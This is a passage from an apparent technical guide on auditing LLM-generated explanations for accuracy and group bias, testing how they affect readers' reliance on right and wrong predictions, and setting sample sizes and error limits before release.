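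Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in accuracy, none of them in Claude or GPT-4.1. They attribute all 19 to errors that sound plausible, but their table lists the cause of six as unclear. Some of the six may be chance results, because the researchers corrected for multiple testing separately within each combination of dataset, model and attribute, and the audit contained hundreds of combinations. The finding about work experience is more trustworthy because the mistake is visible in the texts and affected women and younger employees in the same way.

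In other kinds of text, a label can cause factual errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, asked seven models questions about short scenes with several people. They changed only the people's social attributes, such as age or income, so that a scene fitted a stereotype, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. These changes affected how often the models misread the scene, for instance by naming the boy when the text was about the girl. Such mix-ups are less likely in a letter about one applicant, but a bank should test joint applications from couples.

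### When stating the attribute changes the text

An explanation whose reasons are all correct can still change when the prompt states the person's race or health. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made the fewest sign errors, produced half of the audit's 34 significant differences in what the texts covered. In the law school data, it added a disclaimer such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision" for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers presented the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%.

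The disclaimer is true, but it uses up part of a 250-word limit. Claude's letters always included the three main reasons. The law school files contained only three other inputs that an explanation could mention, such as the applicant's grades. Across the 50 non-white applicants, the letters mentioned these other inputs 42 times with race and sex withheld and 22 times with both disclosed, or about four fewer mentions for every ten letters.

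Van den Bulck and colleagues conclude that non-white applicants get less explanation when race is disclosed. This is true compared with letters to the same applicants when race is withheld, but the audit found no significant gap between white and non-white applicants in how many explanatory details they received.

The errors about students' health are more serious. GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health and 2% of those in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health had affected the result, although the prompt stated that the scoring model hadn't used health. When the researchers relabelled students in good health as being in poor health, the share of explanations that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. A student who reads that her illness led to the extra classes is getting a false explanation, which she may find hurtful.

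The differences in tone are harder to interpret. The researchers counted words from a list of about 2,000 positive and 4,800 negative English words that others had compiled for product reviews:

tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

GPT-4.1's explanations scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys in the Portuguese data. Presenting girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, and withholding sex removed the gap, so the sex label was almost certainly the cause. But in a text with 20 words from the list, the gap amounts to less than one word. The list also counts "risk" as negative even in "bad credit risk", the name of the prediction. No students read these texts, so it's unknown whether anyone would notice the difference.

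### Why neither remedy is enough

A more accurate language model and a prompt without protected attributes solve different parts of the problem.

| | Less accurate model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attributes disclosed** | Gaps in accuracy, coverage and tone | Gaps in coverage and tone |
| **Attributes withheld** | Gaps in accuracy, a few in coverage | No significant gap between groups |

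Withholding an employee's sex can't stop a model from misinterpreting a short career, because the career is still in the employee's record. It can even make explanations less accurate. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's details with those most common among successful employees. It told people who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers" in 6 of 38 cases when the attributes were disclosed and in 20 of 38 when they were withheld. The share of values it stated correctly for women fell from 96% to 84% when the attributes were withheld. The audit doesn't explain these increases in error, which a developer who removed the attributes as a precaution would not expect.

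The bottom right cell of the table is the best available starting point but weak evidence that the problem is gone. With 50 people in each group, a study would miss a true difference of 40% in one group and 60% in the other about half the time. The audit also used only one prompt, and a bank's own prompt could bring the gaps back. It covered one language and one explanation per case, and it didn't look at combinations such as older women.

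A bank that withholds the attributes from the prompt still needs them to check in an audit whether this safeguard works. It can store them separately, without giving them to the language model, and use them only to compare finished letters.

### Unequal summaries of identical care records

Summaries of care records can leave out a lot without saying anything false. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. He had Llama 3 rewrite each note with the person's sex changed, then kept only pairs in which every sentence had the same number of words in both versions. He excluded notes that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

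Llama 3's own summaries showed no significant differences between women and men, but those by Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, showed many. The table gives word counts for Gemma's summaries of the same notes.

| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes", which delay or replace the facts. In one pair of summaries, the man had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman was independent "despite her limitations".

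The average gap was small. Gemma used about 4.1 words related to physical health per summary of a man and 3.9 per summary of a woman. But a care manager decides about one person at a time, and in pairs like these the man would seem to need help more urgently. Rickman didn't test whether care managers who read such summaries offer women less help.

Across all the summaries, Rickman counted only 18 medical terms that were not in the notes, 11 for women and seven for men, so a check for fabrications would have found almost nothing. The difference between the summaries for women and men came from what Gemma left out or made vague. A developer therefore has to count the facts that remain in each version, such as diagnoses, falls and hospital stays.

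Tone scores would have been misleading here. Women's summaries scored as more positive because they mentioned fewer health problems, which is a disadvantage in a system that allocates care by need. The scoring tools were also unreliable. Rickman rejected one because it gave different scores to the original notes depending only on the person's sex. Scores from the two he kept had a correlation of only 0.09.

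### How to build a fair pair

Swapping an attribute in a badly built pair of prompts measures something other than the effect of that attribute. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions. Six models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons with the original question.

This figure doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex. When a question didn't open with an age, the software filled in 45, even in a case about a newborn. It also put the phrase in front of a question about statistics, where it made no sense. Comparing the six versions with one another would have been more informative than comparing each with the original, since all six contain a similar phrase. Purkayastha and colleagues call the method a stress test, and no clinician checked the results.

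*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, uses more careful pairs:

1. Change the patient's sex and first name, and keep the symptoms, vital signs, medical history, drugs and allergies the same.
2. Leave out cases in which the change would be impossible or medically relevant, such as pregnancy. This removed 22 cases.
3. Make another version that changes only the sex and keeps the name.
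4. Make a version that changes only the name, to one typical of the same sex and race, such as "Keisha" to "Aaliyah".
5. Run identical files more than once to measure random variation.

The name change in step 4 is a useful control. If replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" alters as many explanations as changing the patient's sex does, the model is probably reacting to any small change in the text.

An auditor should read each pair of explanations side by side, especially if the recommendation changed. *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, a small audit of three tools, reports that one gave opposite risk estimates to a man and a woman with identical symptoms and justified them with contradictory arguments.

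Counting words, as in the care study, requires a lot of text. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models give feedback on 600 school essays while varying what the prompt stated about the student. The lists of words that distinguished one group's feedback from another's became fairly stable at about 300 essays per group. Smaller samples can still be enough for narrower questions, such as whether each letter mentions the applicant's grades.

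### When age or sex belongs in an explanation

Explanations should sometimes differ between groups. Doctors judge a haemoglobin reading against different normal ranges for men and women, so an explanation that ignored a patient's sex could be wrong. As a rule of thumb, Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that a difference can be legitimate personalisation if it comes from details in a person's file, as when an explanation mentions a woman's strong grades, but generally is not if it comes only from the group label.

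The rule works well for loans and jobs, where the scoring model may not use the attribute, but it has exceptions in both directions. The reversed work experience came from details in the file and was still harmful. In medicine, a patient may need an explanation that differs because of the label.

A study of asthma care shows that the same sentence can be reasonable in one case and a stereotype in another. In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write 560 plans for a five-year-old boy. The medical facts stayed the same, but the boy was called either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington and lived either in Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city, or in Indianola, a small town in Mississippi.

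| Boy's name and home | Money-related terms per 1,000 words | Plans that recommended a social worker or similar help |
|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.00 | 28% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.94 | 46% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.73 | 71% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.54 | 78% |

Some of the difference between the towns is sensible, because a family in Indianola probably lives far from a specialist. But the name "DeShawn" raised the rate of money-related terms by 47% (95% interval 23% to 77%) after adjustment for the model and the length of the plan, even though a first name doesn't indicate what a family can afford.

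The study used only one name for each group, so other names might have had a different effect. The result was also less certain when Liu and colleagues treated the 20 plans that each model wrote for each boy as a single observation. It is unclear whether the extra text did harm, since many families would welcome help with insurance. But the text was based on a guess about this family, and Liam's parents might have needed the help just as much.

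It is harder to judge whether some differences are biased or justified. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing plans for one scene, in which a heart patient becomes upset because a nurse can't find a vein. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were more likely than those for young adults to include family support (1.62 times) and pain management (1.33 times). Failed needle insertions hurt patients of any age, and while an older patient may well want a relative nearby, a young one may too.

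When developers ask models to personalise feedback on schoolwork without defining personalisation, the feedback can differ between social groups. Tan and colleagues told models to address the student's needs and added one fact about the student. For the same essays, students labelled Hispanic received more comments on English grammar and fewer on their arguments, much like students labelled as English learners. Students labelled Black received more praise and less criticism, which gives them less to work on, even though it may sound kind. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

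Prompting a model to "be unbiased" doesn't solve this. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the correct answer treated two groups differently, for example because American law does. Instructions to avoid bias made the models worse at those questions in nearly every test. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it when told to avoid bias. In a clinical tool, the same instruction might suppress a warning that applies only to women.

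*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that performance improved across ten models and four sets of test questions when the model first decided whether a group difference mattered in the case at hand, and only then answered. This approach is promising for explanations too, but the test questions had known answers, so a developer would have to test it on free text.

An auditor can separate personalisation from stereotyping more reliably by deciding what is allowed before reading any output:

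1. With an expert in the field, list the ways in which the text may depend on each attribute, and the evidence for each. For a loan letter, the list may be empty.
2. Generate the swapped pairs and mark every difference in content.
3. Accept a difference if it is on the list and correct for this person.
4. Treat any other difference as a possible stereotype, and look for a fact in the file that would justify it.
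5. Look for differences that are on the list but missing from the text.

An auditor can summarise the result with two scores that Wang and colleagues devised for their questions. Suppose the auditor examines 100 pairs of medical explanations, 20 of which should differ between men and women. The model's texts differ in 30 pairs, including 15 of the 20 that should. The first score is the share of necessary distinctions that the model made, which is 15/20, or 75%. The second is the share of the model's distinctions that were justified, which is 15/30, or 50%. A model that always wrote identical texts would get zero on the first score but a perfect result on an ordinary test for bias.

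The fourth step often reveals that the model is using the attribute in place of a fact that nobody recorded. In the asthma example, the clinic could ask every family about insurance and transport and put the answers in the prompt. The model would then not need to infer them from the boy's name, and the clinic could leave the name out.

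## Testing the explanations on users before release

A loan explanation can match its table of reasons, treat men and women alike and still lead a loan officer to approve a bad loan. If the scoring model is wrong about an applicant, an accurate explanation of its prediction still gives the officer reasons to believe it. The checks described so far compare a text with its source or with other texts, so they can't measure what a reader does with it. For example, most of the explanations that misled lay people about moles contained no invented signs. To learn how an explanation affects decisions, a developer has to test it on the people who will read it.

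### Three versions of the same cases

In the simplest useful trial, all participants judge the same cases with the same predictions but are randomly assigned to three groups. One group sees only the prediction, the second also reads the explanation, and the third reads uninformative text of the same length instead of the explanation. For a loan tool, this text could describe how the scoring model compares applications with earlier loans. That description is true of every applicant, so it gives a loan officer no reason to believe a particular prediction. If the third group's decisions still differ from the first group's, people are responding to the presence of text rather than its content.

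The table gives invented results for a tool that is right about 90% of applicants.

| What officers saw | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 80% | 30% | 79% |
| With uninformative text | 84% | 36% | 82% |
| With explanation | 90% | 40% | 87% |

The last column obscures a harm, as average accuracy did in the mole experiment. Officers who read the explanation followed wrong predictions 10 points more often, and uninformative text alone accounted for 6 of those points. Testing a fourth group without the tool is worth the expense, because people may do better with neither the prediction nor the text.

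The trial needs far more wrong predictions than everyday use would supply. The best ones are mistakes the tool has really made, since a prediction that someone has reversed by hand may be easy to spot. The product's own model should explain them with its usual prompt. Researchers polished the phishing warnings before testing them, but a trial should use unedited explanations if nobody will vet them after release. But if half the predictions are wrong, participants may become suspicious and follow fewer of them than they would in a product that is usually right.

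A refused applicant has no prediction to follow, so a trial of refusal letters needs to measure other choices. Participants could read an applicant's details and a refusal letter, with some letters using the wrong account balance. They would then decide whether to dispute the refusal and what to change before applying again.

### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer questions, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. They analysed only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees with the advice can't be seen to follow it. They then calculated how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and how often they followed advice that would not. They also combined the two rates:

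appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. In the invented loan trial, the ratio is 80/30, or 2.7, for the prediction alone and 90/40, or 2.3, with the explanation. A developer should report both rates, because the ratio alone is misleading. A text that made officers ignore almost all predictions, following 20% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones, would have a ratio of 4.0.

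Asking users for an answer before they see the advice can change how they use it. If the product will show its prediction immediately, the trial should too. Testers can then use the group without the tool to measure how often people make the same mistakes unaided.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 30% of users follow a wrong prediction when they see it alone, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 40% with the explanation. If each person judges one wrong case, the usual formula is

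people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.40, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 people per group, which is about 1,060 for three groups. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly 1,400 people per group.

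Few banks can recruit 350 loan officers for each version of a text. Each officer can judge several wrong cases instead, but one person's answers tend to resemble one another, so four answers from one officer are worth less than one answer from each of four. If k is the number of wrong cases per person and r is the correlation between that person's answers, the developer multiplies the number of people by

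[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

If each officer judges four wrong cases and the correlation is 0.2, about 140 officers per group are enough. Using ten wrong cases each reduces this only to about 100 officers, and each officer would then have to judge 100 cases in all, instead of 40, to keep the tool 90% accurate. The wrong cases should also differ from one officer to the next where possible, or the result may depend on a few unusual applicants.

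Even a trial with 350 people in each of two groups can miss a harmful effect. If 30% of each group followed the wrong prediction, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

### Highly rated explanations that did not help

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations that score highly for writing quality also help readers make better judgements. A conventional model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into prose. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models had averaged 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 on automatic ratings of qualities such as coherence and plausibility. The two models then acted as the readers in five experiments, making 2,730 judgements about 60 forecasts and altered versions of them.

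| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in the experiment with uninformative text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when its main inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
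| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains was statistically significant, but 60 forecasts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The readers also had the table of SHAP values whether or not they saw the prose explanations. A language model can read such a table easily, so it has less to gain from an explanation than a person who can't.

The last row shows the clearest result. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data by replacing recent electricity use with figures that were wrong for the season, such as low consumption in winter. The SHAP values described how the forecasting model had used these false figures, and the explanations restated those values in sensible prose. The model readers then caught half as many bad forecasts.

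Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate signal when the inputs are unusual, preferably before the explanation. A bank could have a program compare each application with the data used to train its scoring model and display a fixed notice if, say, the income is ten times the highest in those data. The trial should include such unusual applications, because explanations may do harm there even if they do none on ordinary applications.

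As the uninformative text, the researchers gave readers an explanation of a different forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with the mismatched one. They conclude that text raised confidence whatever its content. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase with mismatched text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and in the other four experiments explanations raised average confidence by at most about 0.1 points.

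Mismatched text may also be a poor control in a loan trial, because an officer who reads about a 60-month term when the file lists 48 months will notice the error and may start to distrust the tool. A general paragraph about how the model works avoids that problem.

### Why model readers can't replace people

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they used language models in place of human readers, and they call for studies with people. The best reason to insist on such studies is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues with 1,298 British adults. Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. The control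 group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People given a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

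The simulated patients were language models, which received the same scenarios and consulted the same assistants as the people. They did better than people, but their results in a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose an action there, and didn't predict at all how well people named a condition. The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

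Participants failed partly because they gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out something important. That can't happen when a tool writes an explanation from a complete file. But participants also failed to use what the models told them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and roughly half or more of those correct suggestions never reached the participant's final answer. A reader of a loan explanation could overlook the important sentence in the same way.

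A smaller study used fixed explanations, which are closer to what a decision-support tool provides. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. When language models made the predictions, over a wider set of explanations, accuracy rose by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people had answered, a model's prediction matched the person's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

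Newer models may imitate readers better, but a developer would have to check this by comparing their responses with people's responses to the same texts. Until then, model readers are useful for cheaply discarding weak drafts before the trial with users.

### Arguments for and against the answer

If a trial finds that an explanation makes people follow wrong predictions, the developer can change the explanation, for example by presenting the case against the prediction as well as the case for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this approach on problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four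 of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |

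Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that three kinds of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although they conclude that only the two-sided explanation did. The full reasoning produced the same gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as the two-sided explanation. People who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The two-sided explanation did lead to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when a mistake is dangerous.

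Even that advantage is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Compared with no explanation, the two-sided text lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of 7, even if every judgement is treated as independent.

People trust correct advice somewhat less after reading the two-sided text than after reading a one-sided argument. If these rates held for a tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, replacing the one-sided text with the two-sided one would prevent people from accepting about 11 wrong answers but lead them to reject about 57 more right ones. The change would reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might be the case when the tool assesses a possible melanoma, but not when it assesses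 a suspicious newsletter.

Readers also have to read two arguments, so the trial should record how long they take. As with warnings, the prompt should let the model report that it found no objection, so that it doesn't have to invent one.

Asking readers which version they prefer would have favoured the wrong one. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, the two-sided text 72% and the full reasoning 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right.

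### Sources and visible contradictions

A developer can also give readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Minutes per question (AI right / wrong) |
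|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points without reducing agreement with right ones. The sources added 13 seconds per question when the AI was right and 23 when it was wrong. People agreed with wrong answers least often when they saw sources without an explanation, but they also agreed with right answers less often than when they saw both.

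All of the sources were real and relevant, and most were accurate, which a developer can't assume about a language model's citations. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people did open a source for a wrong answer, they gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. The people who opened sources may simply have been more careful, and most of their answers were still wrong. Sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 with the answer alone), so some readers probably treated the links as a sign of quality.

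A tool that works from a file could print the relevant line next to each claim, so the reader wouldn't have to click to see it. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, but an officer who sees "48 months" beside the sentence about loan length has less reason to skip checking it.

Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't, with no significant difference in the time they took. The contradictions occurred in only three explanations and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect. No right answer had a contradictory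 explanation, so it is unknown how much such contradictions would reduce trust in correct advice.

Kim and colleagues propose that software detect and highlight contradictions. For a loan letter, it would be safer to hold the text back and have someone examine the prediction as well. A correction step that just makes the prose consistent could remove the reader's only clue that something is wrong.

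### Disclaimers

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is the cheapest remedy, and companies use it widely. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people deal with false AI output while trying to complete a task, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies examined. In one trial they cite, medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT about as readily with the standard warning as without it. In another study, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements.

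Bo and colleagues obtained one of the better results for a disclaimer by adding a sentence that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. They also tested highlighting the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives their results for difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test.

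| Change to the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied only | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer raised the appropriate reliance ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04) and added almost no time. The other two changes reduced reliance on wrong advice more, but they also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, though those decreases could be due to chance. Both took significantly longer to read. Participants rated the advice less helpful with any of the three changes.

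The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The share of people who adopted bad estimates outright fell from 32% to 21%, but the share who adopted good ones also fell, from 47% to 39%, though this second drop may be due to chance. Each participant saw the disclaimer at most four times, too few to test for habituation, which Bo and colleagues consider a risk in longer use.

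Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things a trial should measure: whether people doubt the text, check it and follow it. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people followed it. If a disclaimer has no effect, the developer needs to know whether officers never opened the file or opened it and missed the error, because better wording might help only in the first case. Developers can usually find out by recording which pages participants open and asking them afterwards what they doubted.

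The review finds more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. It cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A bank could write these descriptions from its own accuracy checks. If some sign errors remain after correction, the notice could read, "These explanations sometimes reverse the effect of credit history. Compare that line with the table." An officer can do that in a few seconds. Because the notice may lead officers to reject the line about credit history even when it is correct, the trial should test the notice in a separate group and include many cases in which that line is correct.

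## Deciding whether to release: sample sizes, error limits and legal duties

Before deciding on release, a developer needs limits to compare with the error counts from checking the texts and the results of the user trial. It should write these limits down before it sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a product can persuade itself to accept an error rate it would have rejected at the start. It should compare each limit with the highest error rate that is plausible given the test results, which can be well above the rate that reviewers measured.

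### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen letters and find no serious error. If 1% of all the bank's letters contained one, the chance of drawing 300 sound letters would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a rate of about 1% is still possible, and at that rate a product that showed a million explanations would show 10,000 bad ones. The general form of this calculation is the rule of three:

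highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of samples, if none contains an error

The 3 comes from the usual 95% confidence level, because setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small. To support a limit of 0.1%, reviewers have to read 3,000 letters without finding a serious error, and for 0.01% they have to read 30,000. Finding one serious error in 300 letters raises the highest plausible rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%.

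A test that allows no errors also rejects many good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.25%, a quarter of the 1% limit, would get through 300 letters without an error only 47% of the time. If the bank instead reads 775 letters and allows up to three errors, it has the same protection against a rate above 1% as with the 300-letter test, and the good tool passes 87% of the time. The bank has to choose the sample size and error limit in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if it keeps reading letters until the result looks acceptable.

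The rule also assumes that the samples are independent. The bank learns little more from ten letters about each of 30 applicants than from one letter about each, because the language model will probably repeat its mistakes about the same file. If the team rewrites the prompt after finding an error, it needs a new sample, because the new prompt may work better on the cases in the old sample than on others.

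### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Few teams can read thousands of letters, so most will use an automatic checker, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the checker flags 8% of the letters. The bank has tested it on letters with known errors, of which it caught 90%, and on sound letters, of which it wrongly flagged 3%. Then

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

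which is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 5.7%. In 10,000 letters, about 575 are bad. The checker flags 517 of these along with 283 sound letters, and it misses 58. If the bank holds back everything the checker flags, 58 of the remaining 9,200 letters are bad, or 0.6%. Both figures are useful. The 5.7% describes the language model, and the 0.6% describes what applicants would receive.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the bank measured the 3% on only 300 sound letters, the real false-flag rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%, and the corrected error rate could range from 7.4% down to 2.8%. The catch rate matters less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only to 6.5%.

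The formula is unreliable for rare errors. If one letter in 1,000 contains a serious error, the checker will flag about 309 of 10,000 letters, but only nine of those will be seriously wrong. A tiny mistake in the false-flag rate would then change the estimate by more than nine letters. Instead, a person should read the flagged letters, count the confirmed errors and divide by the catch rate, so nine confirmed errors would imply about ten in total. The catch rate must be measured on errors of the same kind, because a checker that finds nearly every wrong number may miss many reversed signs.

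Human reviewers miss errors too. If they catch 90% of serious ones, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.1%, not 1%.

### Different limits for different errors

A single limit for all errors would treat two swapped reasons like a reversed one. A bank might set limits like these for its refusal letters (the numbers are invented):

| Error | Effect on the applicant | Highest acceptable rate | Clean sample needed |
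|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign, invented reason or missing main reason | She works on the wrong problem and can't tell | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Wrong loan length | She probably notices and complains | 1% | 300 |
| Two reasons of similar size in the wrong order | Little | 5% | 60 |

The error limits should be based on the expected harm. If the bank refuses 20,000 people a year and 0.1% of the letters are seriously wrong, about 20 people will receive one. Someone at the bank has to be willing to defend that number, which is easier if those people can get a correction quickly.

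Sampling can't show that the worst errors are rare enough. Suppose a hospital tool writes a million explanations a year, and the hospital will accept at most one that leaves out a dangerous allergy. To show that the tool meets this limit, reviewers would have to read three million explanations without finding such an omission. The hospital has to prevent this error with a program that checks each drug against the allergy list, and use its samples to look for allergies the program can't detect.

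### Rare groups and false alarms

If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 300 letters will include about six from that group. Finding no errors in those six letters is still compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. Van den Bulck and colleagues ran into this problem in their audit, even though they chose their German loan cases to represent small groups as fully as possible. Only two of the 100 applicants were not foreign workers, so the comparison by worker status could show almost nothing.

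To be as sure about a small group as about everyone else, a bank needs as many letters from that group as it needs overall. It can draw them from several years of old applications. When it combines the results, it should weight each group by its real share, but it should also report each group separately. If 10% of letters are wrong in the small group and 1% in the rest, the overall rate of 1.2% would hide the problem.

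Explanations of wrong predictions need their own sample for the same reason. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 wrong predictions. If reviewers find nothing misleading in those 30 texts, up to 10% of such texts could still be misleading. A developer of phishing warnings has to take particular care, because a test set of known attacks contains no false alarms.

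### What a change of model or prompt does to old results

Test results describe one combination of language model, prompt and data. A small change can matter a great deal, and a developer can't tell in advance whether it will help or hurt. In the study of doctors' notes, one revised prompt cut major omissions by more than half. In the loan and employment audit, leaving protected attributes out of the prompt made one model misstate more facts.

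The developer should therefore repeat the accuracy tests whenever it changes the language model, the prompt, the scoring model, the documents the language model can search or the risk limit. A stricter risk limit, for example, produces more refusals in which every listed reason is favourable, and language models tend to invent problems in these cases. The provider may update the language model without notice, so the developer should use a fixed version where the provider offers one.

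A team can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same files and having reviewers read the pairs that differ, which quickly shows whether the new version is worse. The final figures still have to come from files that nobody used to improve the prompt. The user trial is too expensive to repeat for every change in wording, but a new model that writes more persuasively, or a prompt that asks for a different kind of argument, could change how often readers follow wrong predictions.

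### Four ways to use the results

| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
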